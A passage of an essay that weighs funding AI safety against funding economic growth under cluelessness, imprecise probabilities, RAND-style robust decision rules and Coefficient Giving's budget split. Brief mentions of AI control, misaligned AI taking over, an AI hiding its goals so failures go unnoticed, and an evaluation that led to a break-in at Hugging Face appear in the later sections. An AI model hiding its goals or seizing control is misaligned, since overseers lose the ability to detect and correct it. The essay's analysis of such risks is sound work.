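The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and it is the only term that counts under Maxipok. In the essay's main example, terrorists may soon be able to make weapons that kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian rule that made the future 5% worse for as long as it lasted. The first term is a gain of 1% of the future's value and the second a loss of 5%, so the world government would do more harm than good, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it.

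Maxipok would still be a good rule if every future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. Bostrom has suggested that this may be roughly true, because any reasonably good civilisation might improve until it was close to the best. MacAskill's side replies that an immortal dictator who controlled the whole world might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care, so the resulting society could fall anywhere between terrible and wonderful. Great wealth might let people spend more on their ideals once they had satisfied their own wants, but those ideals could be wrong, and they might spend the wealth on endless temples.

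Another defence of Maxipok holds that value has an upper limit. Most people would say that a world of a hundred billion happy, free and peaceful people already has much of the value that any future could have, and would not risk it for a tiny chance of something better. If so, many futures are close to the limit, and survival is most of what matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that this idea is intuitive but denies that it justifies Maxipok. People are unsure which theory of value is right, and later generations may divide the universe's resources among groups with very different aims, which would produce many futures of middling value.

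All this matters only if something other than a catastrophe can have lasting effects, which the essay argues advanced AI could make possible within this century. Whoever controls such systems might be able to make a constitution, a distribution of power or a set of values more or less permanent. People may also soon decide what rights digital minds have and who owns the resources of space. Tarsney's doubt about reforms would then be much weaker, because no later government could undo them after such a lock-in. Thorstad's point would still apply. If extinction remains a 20% risk in every century, making all later centuries 1% better gains only about 1% of the value of four centuries.

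The case for lasting improvements supports investing in growth less than one might expect. The essay's suggestions include spreading control of advanced AI among several countries and companies, putting expiry dates on major treaties about digital rights and space, and delaying claims to territory beyond the Earth. These are aimed at particular decisions, so they resemble targeted work even though they aren't meant to prevent extinction. General prosperity would help only if it changed who makes those decisions, or how well they make them, before they are made.

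## When even the direction of an effect is unknown

If a grant meant to lower the risk of catastrophe raises it instead, the harm can last as long as the benefit would have. Most of the calculations so far assume that safety work makes AI safer and that growth makes people better off. *Cluelessness* means having no adequate grounds to say whether an act's total effects are better or worse than those of an alternative. A clueless donor doesn't know whether Δp is above or below zero.

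### Effects that cancel

As a child, Johann Kühberger saved another boy from drowning in the Danube, and he said that the boy was Adolf Hitler. Max Tremmel, a priest who succeeded Kühberger as director of music at Passau cathedral, used to tell the story. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, uses it to show how badly an obviously good deed can turn out.

Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, turned this worry into an argument against consequentialism, the view that consequences determine whether an act is right. We know almost nothing about most of the consequences of our actions, so on this view we know almost nothing about what we should do. A forum post with the same title replies that consequences can matter even if nobody can see them.

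Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains why the distant effects of an act don't fade away. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay her, and both of you then delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of your stopping.

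These effects won't balance out exactly either. Suppose helping her does one unit of good and has a million later effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm. The later effects will typically add up to about 800 units of good or harm, so the help hardly affects whether the act turns out well.

Greaves argues that this kind of ignorance doesn't stop us from making good decisions. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. We should assign both stories the same probability, so they cancel out in the expected value, leaving only the direct benefit of helping her. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*.

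Her answer depends on giving possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. This principle led to contradictions in the bloxor example. She accepts that it fails as a general rule, but thinks some restricted version must be right, because we rely on it whenever we give an unfamiliar coin a 50% chance of landing heads. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and harder cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

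### Reasons on both sides

In what Greaves calls *complex cluelessness*, we have some reason to think that one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better than another's, and some reason to think the opposite. We don't know how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a donation for bed nets. Saving children could increase the population, but studies disagree about whether parents then have so many fewer children that the population doesn't grow. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good, since it would put more strain on the natural world but also produce more inventions. Foreign charities may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so we have no grounds for giving them equal weight and treating them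 as cancelling out.

A growth grant and an AI safety grant belong in this class. Each will change who meets whom and which children are born, and those effects cancel out, as they do in the case of the old lady. But growth also gives societies more money for protection and spreads the means of doing harm, while safety research may make AI systems both easier to control and more profitable to build. These tendencies are systematic, and different evidence supports each one.

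Greaves and MacAskill accept that work on AI safety is very uncertain, but they think it too pessimistic to insist that the work is no more likely to help than to harm. They are probably right, but the donor also needs to know how large the help or harm would be. A grant with a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one unit and a 40% chance of raising it by two raises the risk by 0.2 units on average.

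### How safety work might backfire

Cowen suspects that talk about the dangers of AI has made AI riskier. People who hear that AI may become the most powerful technology in history could decide that they had better build it first. Amodei worried about such dangers and went on to co-found Anthropic, which fits Cowen's suspicion. But this doesn't show that the risk is higher as a result, because a company that worries about safety may be more careful than the one that would have taken its place. If Cowen is also right that little can slow AI down, a safety advocate is unlikely to speed it up much today, though advocates may have had more influence when the field was small.

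Another charge is that safety research helps companies sell AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. Researchers worried about safety did much of the early work on it, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. Defenders reply that companies already wanted models that follow instructions and would have found a similar method. In that case, the research still brought commercial AI forward by months or years, leaving less time to prepare.

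Whether the gain outweighs this drawback depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose a method cuts a 5% risk by a hundredth, or 0.05 percentage points, but makes dangerous systems arrive a month sooner. If losing a year of preparation adds 0.6 points to the risk, losing a month adds 0.05, which cancels the gain. If losing a year adds only 0.1 points, more than four-fifths of the gain remains.

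In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) applies similar doubts to AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are wrong. Companies that adopt control measures may grow complacent about those goals. A researcher who inspires others to work on control may be drawing them away from something more useful. He gives no evidence that either has happened, but his argument requires only that we cannot rule them out.

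The evidence that evaluations can do harm is firmer. OpenAI's attempt to measure a danger led to a real break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI tightened its precautions afterwards, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the episode raised or lowered the chance of a catastrophe.

### How growth might backfire

Greaves and MacAskill note that technological progress brings new ways for humanity to go extinct as well as protection against the old ones. Cowen, though enthusiastic about growth, expects technological progress to make very powerful weapons cheaper, allowing more and more people to destroy a large part of the world. Suppose each group with such a weapon has a one in 10,000 chance of using it in any year. With ten groups, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.1% a year, and with a thousand it is nearly 10%. Clancy's fear that small groups will design viruses is an example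 of this problem.

The record of nuclear weapons is mildly reassuring. Growth has made dozens of countries rich enough to build them, yet only nine have them, partly because of treaties and alliances. But a nuclear bomb takes scarce materials and large plants that inspectors can find, while a virus may take only a laboratory and some knowledge. The nuclear record is therefore a weaker defense of a grant that spreads knowledge of biology than of a grant that makes a country richer.

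The main reply to this worry is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that faster growth gets us through the dangerous period sooner. That argument fails if protection lags behind danger, so a growth grant could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. A safety grant could also do either, depending on whether progress in making AI controllable outpaces progress in making it powerful.

### Two grants that nobody can rank

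Mogensen asks what follows if a donor represents such ignorance with imprecise probabilities. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, with Make-A-Wish, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. The average wish costs about $7,500, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that the donor may still be unable to say that the malaria charity does more good, though most people would say it does.

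1. Nearly all of the difference in expected value between two donations comes from their long-run effects. Even a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point in the chance of extinction may outweigh the lives saved now.
2. The evidence about those effects is too thin and conflicting to justify exact probabilities, so a reasonable donor keeps a whole set of probability assignments.
3. The donor should prefer one charity only if its expected value is higher on every assignment in the set.
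4. On at least one reasonable assignment, Make-A-Wish comes out ahead.
5. A donor who cares only about the overall good therefore has no reason to prefer the malaria charity, and no reason to prefer Make-A-Wish either.

Step 3 is one of several possible rules for choosing without exact probabilities. Mogensen admits he cannot prove step 4 and relies on readers finding it plausible. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he cannot find a theory that both supports them and accounts for our ignorance.

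The same reasoning can leave a safety grant and a growth grant unranked. Suppose there are two views of the world. On the "control view", safety research works and growth mainly spreads dangerous tools. A $100 million safety grant then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 in 10 million (the one in two million from the earlier illustration), while a growth grant of the same size raises it by 1 in 10 million. On the "wealth view", safety research mainly speeds up AI and richer societies become safer, so the safety grant raises the chance by 3 in 10 million and the growth grant lowers it by 1 in 10 million. The table shows how much each grant is expected to lower the chance of catastrophe, in parts per 10 million.

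| Probability of the control view | Safety grant | Growth grant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| 40% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 80% | +3.4 | −0.6 |

If the evidence allows any probability from 20% to 80%, each grant's expected effect is positive at some of those probabilities and negative at others, so neither grant beats keeping the money across the whole range. Neither grant beats the other across the whole range either, because the safety grant is better above 40% and the growth grant is better below it. But keeping the money is never the best option, because at least one grant does some good at every probability.

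If the two grants were exactly equally good, a small bonus for one would make it better. But adding 0.1 to the growth grant in every row only moves the crossover from 40% to 41% and leaves the grants unranked, so they are not tied. Philosophers call such options *incomparable*.

Two grants can still be comparable when both of their ranges cross zero. A safety grant that produces the same research as another and also pays for something harmless and useful is better at every probability, even though the two ranges overlap almost entirely. Evidence can also settle the choice without making the probabilities exact. For example, evidence that the control view is more than 40% likely would make the safety grant the better choice.

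A critic quoted in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* asks why doubts about bed nets should bear on AI safety. By themselves they don't, because each comparison needs its own evidence. But Mogensen has separate doubts about work on AI risk, and wrote in 2019 that there was no good evidence that it achieved its ultimate aims and that none was on the way. Researchers have since shown that training can change how a model behaves in tests, but they still cannot observe how this affects the chance of catastrophe.

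### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The example above assumes that the donor has at least listed the right possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill, like Beckstead with his reader of 1500, use the past to warn that this may not be so. Medieval longtermists might have spread Christianity, perhaps violently, and never thought of trying to start the Industrial Revolution sooner, and we may be missing something equally important.

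DiGiovanni calls this problem *unawareness* and distinguishes between possible outcomes that no one has thought of and those that people have thought of only in terms too vague to evaluate. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI leaves nothing for humans and one in which it leaves them 1% of the reachable universe.

He therefore extends the set of probabilities to cover different ways of filling in the details, plus a catch-all for everything nobody has imagined. In his illustration, work on AI control changes the chance that AI with the wrong goals seizes the future by between −2 and +1 percentage points. It changes the chance that relatively benevolent humans shape the future by −0.5 to +1 points, and the chance of outcomes in the catch-all by −2.1 to +2.6. He says he made these numbers up, and his point is that no evidence supports narrower ranges.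 Some of the resulting estimates imply that the work does good, and others that it does harm.

DiGiovanni argues against assuming that the good and bad surprises in the catch-all cancel, because discovering one new possibility should change what we expect of the rest. For example, someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds might realise that sympathy for AI systems could help dangerous ones gain power. The campaigner would then have to decide whether to expect more bad surprises, and how many. People may also be more likely to think of outcomes that favour what they already want to do, or that they find interesting, so the possibilities on anyone's list may be a biased sample of those that exist.

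A reader of DiGiovanni's later summary argues that if a discovery shows which way our estimates are wrong, we can correct them and will no longer be clueless. That works when the direction of the bias is clear, but DiGiovanni thinks it usually isn't, because a preference for action makes projects look better than they are and a fear of risk makes them look worse.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) summarises the argument in three premises. The first is that to prefer one act for the sake of the overall good, we need grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. The second is that we have no such grounds if we understand the consequences too vaguely. The third is that we do understand them too vaguely, for any pair of acts. The EA Forum has since run an essay competition for critics of the argument, announced in *Cluelessness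 Critiques Week*.

The third premise is the most doubtful. People do better than chance in ordinary decisions without listing every outcome. DiGiovanni answers that we can trust such judgements where we understand how things work and have often succeeded before, and that neither is true of the far future. But understanding and past success are matters of degree, and they vary between grants. Engineers understand fairly well why an AI system that cannot reach the internet is less able to attack a company, but they understand much less about how a better-informed public would treat digital minds in the year 2200.

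### Going with a best guess

The simplest response is to choose one probability and act on it. In the two-view example, a donor who settles on 50% expects the safety grant to lower the risk by 1 in 10 million and the growth grant to leave it unchanged, so the donor funds safety. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* proposes doing this for bed nets by estimating how likely they are to raise fertility, how likely that is to affect the long run, and so on.

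Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile probabilities, meaning best guesses that could easily change with more thought or evidence. A donor deciding today should make the same choice whether a 50% estimate is fragile or firm, but has more reason to investigate first if it is fragile. According to DiGiovanni's summary, Lewis also thinks our intuitions only have to be slightly better than chance to be useful. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has checked intuitions about total consequences against the truth, so we can't tell whether they are better than chance.

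*Should you go with your best guess* argues that a rational person may leave a degree of belief indeterminate instead of making a best guess. In the example, the evidence doesn't favour 50% over 35%, and at 35% the growth grant is better, so the donor's choice depends on an arbitrary number. But very wide ranges have problems too. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard objects to the earlier proposal that someone who has no evidence about a claim should spread their belief over the whole range from 0 to 1. One of her reasons is that such a person sometimes cannot learn. If the range includes a probability of one in a billion, evidence that favours the claim by 1,000 to 1 raises that probability only to about one in a million. If the range includes probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, no amount of evidence raises its lower bound.

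So the evidence has to limit the range somehow, and people who accept ranges can disagree about how narrow it should be. Greaves and MacAskill work out what someone would have to believe for AI safety to save only 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets save. For example, they could believe that there will be 10¹⁴ future people, that the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion would buy a 0.001% relative reduction in that risk. Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable range includes an estimate so low. But these figures only measure how much good the work does, and DiGiovanni objects that they understate how easily it could do harm. If a reasonable range includes negative numbers, ruling out 0.001 as too low doesn't show that AI safety saves more lives than bed nets.

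### Counting only what we can foresee

A donor could instead set aside every effect whose direction is unknown and choose based on the rest. A donor to the malaria charity does this by counting the children saved and ignoring the size of the population in 2200. DiGiovanni says that anyone who finds this acceptable should arguably favour causes that help people soon.

In the choice between growth and AI safety, this rule favors grants with measured short-term benefits, such as delivering existing vaccines to people who lack them. It doesn't rule out targeted safety work, which can also save people now alive, but funders must be able to foresee whether that work will help or harm. Such a prediction is easier to defend for isolating test systems than for research that companies can also use to improve their products.

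The rule is hard to justify as a way of promoting the overall good. Ignoring effects gives the right expected value when every possible benefit is matched by an equally likely harm of the same size, but when there are real reasons to expect both benefits and harms, the ignored effects may be larger than those that remain. The result also depends on which effects the donor chooses to ignore. For example, changes in fertility after child deaths fall are partly foreseeable, and counting them could make the bed nets look either better or worse.

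Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, offers a better reason to rely on what we can see. She argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, even though nobody can trace the results of a single act. Saving lives and telling the truth may be such patterns. The argument gives the most support to investing in growth, because humanity has a long record of what followed from better medicine and more knowledge. We can't tell from that record whether the same pattern will hold once knowledge makes it possible to kill everyone.

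### Preferring a short path

Davidmanheim (2025) argues in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that preventing extinction is easier than improving the long-run future in other ways. People know the most likely causes of extinction and can act on them directly, for example through biosecurity. He thinks most attempts to steer a civilisation over centuries would do good in some plausible futures and harm in others.

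A simple model shows why it helps to have few steps between a grant and its final effect. Suppose that each step independently has a 10% chance of reversing the effect's direction.

| Steps | Chance that the effect has the intended direction | Expected effect, as a share of the intended one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 76% | 51% |
| 10 | 55% | 11% |

After ten causal steps, the direction of an effect is almost a coin toss. Efforts to prevent AI catastrophe and investments in growth can each involve many steps or few. Using growth as protection against AI takes many steps, and a new theory of alignment may also need many before it affects any system that matters. Keeping an AI system off the internet while it is being tested takes very few, and a vaccine that reaches a patient needs only one or two to save a life.

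In the comments under Davidmanheim's post, Nick Laing lists movements that improved the future by changing something concrete in the present, such as those for the abolition of slavery and votes for women. Nuño Sempere points out that, according to the survey of extinction risks Davidmanheim relies on, extinction events are either historically very improbable or unprecedented, and this introduces deep uncertainty. Both comments weaken the contrast between targeted and broad work, but a short path is still an advantage.

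Acting directly on a target also doesn't prevent side effects. DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways a grant can go wrong. The outcome the donor wants may not be better than the alternative. The grant may also fail to bring about that outcome, or disturb something else. A direct grant is more likely to bring about the outcome, but a control method that works as intended can still make a company overconfident. The best cases act directly and have few ways to affect anything else, and searching the sky for asteroids comes close to meeting both conditions.

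### Which side cluelessness hurts more

If DiGiovanni is right about every pair of acts, nobody can choose between growth and AI safety by comparing their total effects on the world. He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because people can still act on other values, such as compassion and honesty. Those values may favour helping people who are suffering now, but they could also favour protecting one's children from a recklessly developed technology.

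Greaves gives a reason to doubt that the problem is so serious. Choosing a degree, having a child and raising taxes to pay for schools all have the structure of complex cluelessness, yet we would think it unhealthy for someone to be paralysed by these decisions. So either the worry about charity is excessive too, or something other than complex cluelessness explains it. One possible explanation is the stakes, since a parent isn't trying to do the most good possible for everyone who will ever live.

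Cluelessness therefore gives no general advantage to either side. It applies both to the growth advocate's claim that prosperity will make civilisation wiser and to the longtermist's assumption that any work labelled "safety" reduces risk, so neither can use it only against the other. Ignoring the long run slightly favours growth, because its near-term benefits are better measured. If the donor's goal is to prevent catastrophe, a preference for short causal paths slightly favours targeted work.

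How well we can predict whether a grant will help or harm varies more within safety and within growth than between the two. Among safety grants, the direction of the effect is clearest for work such as isolating test systems, which gives a company little to sell, and least clear for research that also makes models more useful. Among growth grants, it is clearest for delivering existing medicines and least clear for spreading knowledge that could also help someone make a weapon. A donor who isn't sure whether to fund growth or safety can still reject the grants on both sides that are most likely to backfire.

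## Rules for choosing when the probabilities are not known

A donor who rejects the grants most likely to backfire will still have both AI safety grants and growth grants to choose from, and the evidence may not show which are better. People who plan water supplies or flood defences decades ahead have a similar problem, and some now compare plans without first agreeing on a forecast.

### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

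RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called *robust decision making* around 2000. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts using this method start from a plan, whereas analysts usually predict the future first and then look for the plan that suits it best.

1. The people responsible for the decision list their goals, their possible plans and the things they are unsure about.
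2. Analysts run computer models hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions to see how each plan performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions that make a plan fail.
4. They compare the cost of protecting the plan against those conditions with the benefit, revise the plan and test it again.

In 2007 RAND used the method to help a water agency in Southern California, whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures. It failed in 120 of them, meaning it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Costs rose this much only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced water imports by more than expected. Failures fell to about 30 when the agency kept the same plan but checked every five years for a growing shortage and corrected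 the plan if necessary. The agency also expanded water recycling and storage, which cut them to 25. Even customers who doubted climate change could support the new plan, because they didn't have to agree on a rainfall forecast.

Analysts can also use the method to find which assumption a disagreement depends on. When Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew federal insurance against terrorism, two government agencies estimated that the insurance would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that if Congress paid almost any other amount, the program would save taxpayers money.

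The method can still use probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a RAND study that compared climate policies in 1,611 possible futures. The study also worked out how likely severe climate damage would have to be for a carbon tax with subsidies to do better than a tax alone. The earlier comparison of AI safety with science used a simple version of this approach to find how much $1 billion would have to lower the risk for safety to be the better choice.

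The whole method is harder to apply to AI. The water agency could model rainfall, aquifers and demand, but nobody has a comparable model of how a safety grant affects the chance of catastrophe. Running a model thousands of times also can't reveal failures that the model doesn't allow for, including those nobody has thought of. Donors can more easily copy the five-year checks, which brought most of the improvement in California.

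### Several meanings of "robust"

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents the method as a way to improve decisions rather than predictions. To decide, people still need a rule for comparing results across futures, and several rules could be called "robust". The table gives invented payoffs for a budget that a donor can divide between growth and targeted work.

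| | All growth | 60% targeted | 90% targeted | All targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk is large and tractable | 10 | 64 | 91 | 100 |
| AI risk is small or intractable | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Targeted work backfires | 10 | −26 | −44 | −50 |

If we leave out the bottom row for now, targeted work has an expected value of 100p, where p is the probability that the risk is large and tractable, and growth has a value of 10. A donor who maximizes expected value should therefore put everything into targeted work if p is above 10%, and everything into growth if p is lower.

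*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Growth always yields 10, and moving any money to targeted work lowers the yield if the risk turns out to be small or intractable. A donor who follows this rule would therefore put everything into growth, even if there were a 99% chance that targeted work would yield ten times as much.

RAND's analysts usually judge plans by their *regret*, which is the difference between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved in the same future. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the donor chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If x is the share of the budget that goes to targeted work, the regrets are:

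Risk large and tractable: 100 − (10 + 90x) = 90(1 − x)

Risk small or intractable: 10 − 10(1 − x) = 10x

The maximum regret is smallest at x = 90%, where the two regrets are equal at 9. A donor who wants to minimize maximum regret therefore puts 90% into targeted work, while a donor who wants the best worst case puts nothing into it.

Targeted work might also backfire, in which case the regret is 60x. Minimax regret then sets x at 60%, where 60x equals 90(1 − x). Maximin still favours putting everything into growth. A one-in-a-billion chance of backfiring makes practically no difference to the expected value, but under minimax regret it still moves 30% of the budget from targeted work to growth.

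A rule that ignores probabilities saves donors from guessing them, but its answer depends on which possible disasters they list. If the worst outcome of targeted work had a value of −890 instead of −50, targeted work's share under minimax regret would fall to 9%. If its worst outcome stayed at −50, but donors added a future in which growth had a value of −200 and targeted work a value of 0, its share would rise to 77%.

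### Good enough in most futures

*Satisficing* means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend *robust satisficing*, or choosing the option that gives a good enough result in the widest range of circumstances. They think people who try to maximise expected value when the odds are unknown may be deceiving themselves.

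Mogensen and Thorstad partially defend this rule by comparing it to an election. The voters are the probabilities that fit the donor's evidence, which together make up the donor's imprecise probability. An option gets a voter's approval if its expected value is good enough at that probability, and the option with the most approvals wins.

If the donor's evidence allows any p from 0 to 100%, and we ignore the possibility of backfiring, the choice depends on what payoff the donor considers good enough. If 10 is enough, growth is preferred because it is acceptable at every probability, while targeted work is acceptable only when p is at least 10%. If the payoff must be at least 20, targeted work is preferred because it is acceptable over 80% of the range and growth is never acceptable.

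Alternatively, each voter could choose only the best option, but Mogensen and Thorstad object that similar options would then split the vote. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with subsidies and 40% prefer the tax alone. If the subsidy plan comes in two versions, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. This doesn't happen if voters can approve both versions. Vote splitting is a serious problem for donors, because anyone can divide one AI safety programme into a dozen slightly different ones.

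Mogensen and Thorstad also think that a fixed threshold is better than a limit on regret. Suppose a donor has to give everything to growth or everything to targeted work. With all three rows of the table, the largest possible regret is 90 for growth and 60 for targeted work, so the donor chooses targeted work. Then someone proposes a watchdog to expose harmful safety research, which would be worth 70 if targeted work backfires and nothing otherwise. The largest regret is now 120 for targeted work, 100 for the watchdog and still 90 for growth, so the donor switches to growth because of a proposal they don't fund.

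A fixed threshold also fits the ordinary idea of a catastrophe. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, there would be no regret in RAND's sense, but it would still be a catastrophe.

Mogensen and Thorstad's main worry about robust satisficing is that it may rely on hidden probabilities. The claim that targeted work is good enough over 80% of the range depends on treating equal parts of the range as equally important. If the donor instead gives equal weight to each tenfold step from one in 10,000 up to 1, probabilities of at least 20% get only about 17% of the weight. The same worry applies to the water agency's results, because 25 failures in 200 futures would be poor protection if those 25 were much more likely than the rest.

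They suggest replying that if the evidence doesn't support any exact probability, none of the probabilities in the range is the correct one, so giving them weights is not the same as saying how likely each is to be correct. But they aren't sure this will persuade people, and the reply doesn't help analysts who count possible futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

There is also little evidence about whether the rule works for decisions whose results take many decades to appear. Even if approving several options is better than choosing one, another voting method that needs no threshold may be better still. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule.

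Robust satisficing can also miss large opportunities. If 10 is good enough, a payoff of 100 counts no more than a payoff of 10. A donor can reduce this problem by using the threshold only to exclude unacceptable grants, but then needs another rule for choosing among the rest, and the probabilities are still unknown.

### Splitting the budget

Karnofsky proposed a less formal approach in *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker makes a best guess at each step of an argument and accepts the conclusion, even if it depends on one enormous number. A cluster thinker reaches a conclusion from each of several perspectives and limits the influence of any single one, especially if it is uncertain. For example, a cluster thinker would consider the argument that AI safety has astronomical value alongside the record of similar projects and the opinions of informed people. Karnofsky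 thinks sequence thinking is good for finding ideas but trusts cluster thinking more for making decisions.

Limiting each perspective's influence has an effect like shrinking a weak estimate towards a prior. It protects the donor from a large mistake in one model, but if the stakes really are enormous, the donor will give them too little weight. It is also hard to check how much influence each perspective should have.

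In 2016 Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to whole budgets. He recommended "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that a funder finds plausible. A worldview here is a combination of moral and factual beliefs, such as the beliefs that future generations matter enormously and that donors can affect their prospects.

One reason is diminishing returns. Suppose the payoffs in the table rise only with the square root of the money spent, so that four times as much money does twice as much good. If targeted work cannot backfire, the split with the highest expected value is:

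x ÷ (1 − x) = (10p)²

The donor should put 20% into targeted work if p is 5%, half if p is 10%, and 80% if p is 20%. So a donor who maximises expected value will also split the budget, without needing a special rule about uncertainty. But this only applies to donors who give enough to use up the best opportunities. Someone with $1,000 can give it all to whichever cause looks better.

Moral disagreement is another reason to split the money. If people with different values had to agree on a division before they knew which of them would control the money, they might all prefer a guaranteed share to the risk of getting nothing. A funder torn between those values might want to give each a guaranteed share too. Splitting also helps a funder learn. If the danger from AI grows, staff who already work on it can spend more money well, and staff who work on growth can do the same if the danger turns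 out to be small.

Splitting the budget can greatly reduce expected value. If returns don't diminish and p is 50%, putting everything into targeted work has an expected value of 50, while dividing the budget equally has an expected value of 30. The shares can also depend on how the funder counts worldviews. Someone who lists housing reform, science and global health as separate outlooks may give them three shares to AI safety's one, much like the vote-splitting problem. The world already spends far more on growth than on AI safety, so a donor deciding where to give next doesn't need to reproduce that mix in their own budget.

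### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Karnofsky helped to build Coefficient Giving, which still divides its money between worldviews. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The three-year minimum for its Abundance and Growth Fund averages about $40 million a year, roughly a quarter of the 2025 total for technical AI safety.

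These figures leave out part of the spending on each side. Coefficient Giving also funds AI governance and has a separate Global Growth Fund. For 2026 it set aside another $175 million for opportunities recommended by GiveWell. On the other side, its $160 million grant to Resolution is by itself larger than the Abundance and Growth Fund's three-year minimum.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive, writes in the letter that he used to doubt that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. As AI models improved, researchers could test more safety methods in experiments. In Coefficient Giving's view, the field had enough useful lines of research by early 2025 and mainly lacked money and skilled people.

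The reasons for funding growth are mostly about returns and timing. Berger and Reid cite Jones and Summers's work on the returns to research. They also saw a political opening because both main American parties had become interested in removing obstacles to building and research. They committed money for three years because that is long enough to see early signs of progress but short enough to change course if the politics shifts.

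About half of the growth fund came from donors other than Good Ventures, including Patrick Collison, and some of them might not have given that money to AI safety. The fund therefore isn't simply money that Coefficient Giving took away from AI safety. Tuna and Moskovitz had to choose only how to use their own half.

According to Berger, Coefficient Giving tries to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", which means moving money until the last dollar does about as much good in each. But it also makes budget decisions between worldviews, and these two practices are hard to combine. To compare the last dollar spent on AI safety with the last spent on growth, Berger needs an exchange rate between a lower risk of catastrophe and higher incomes. Karnofsky recommended dividing money between worldviews partly because he didn't trust such exchange rates.

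Within AI, Coefficient Giving spreads its grants and supports work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". The table shows several things a funder could mean by this. Coefficient Giving also announced that it had put one person, Caleb Watney, in charge of both its American AI policy work and the growth fund. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, which works on both subjects. A single manager may more easily notice when a growth grant would also speed up AI.

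### Resilience

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a way to prepare for AI that doesn't depend on forecasting its dangers. They argue that AI will spread through society over decades, like earlier technologies, and that governments should aim above all for *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

They would strengthen defenses where attacks do damage instead of relying on AI models to refuse harmful requests. For example, a good email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They also want companies to report failures, and they want many developers to have access to good models so that defenders can use them. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

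Resilience is attractive under deep uncertainty because the same defences can work against many dangers, including some that nobody has predicted. Criminals and hostile governments already attack computer systems, so much of it would be worth paying for even if AI posed no catastrophic risk, and a growth advocate could support it for that reason alone.

The main reply is that people cannot recover from a final catastrophe. Suppose the world faces ten recoverable disasters this century, each doing 1 unit of harm, and a 1% chance of a final one that would do 10,000. A resilience programme that halves the damage from every recoverable disaster prevents 5 units of harm. Work to prevent the final catastrophe that lowers its risk by a twentieth, from 1% to 0.95%, also prevents 5 units in expectation. If the final catastrophe would do 100,000 units of harm, the same work prevents 50 units in expectation,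 ten times as much as the resilience programme.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a catastrophe would come without warning. They expect people to learn from smaller failures as AI spreads and to refuse to give unreliable systems much power. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits their view, because it did limited damage and OpenAI then improved its precautions. But people can only learn from failures they notice, and they might not notice any if an AI system hid its goals.

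The reply applies to some kinds of resilience more than others. Better hospitals would help people recover from a disaster but do little to stop an AI system from taking control. Secure computer networks could prevent a small failure from becoming an irreversible one, so they lower the risk of catastrophe as well as the damage from ordinary attacks.

### Grants that serve both aims

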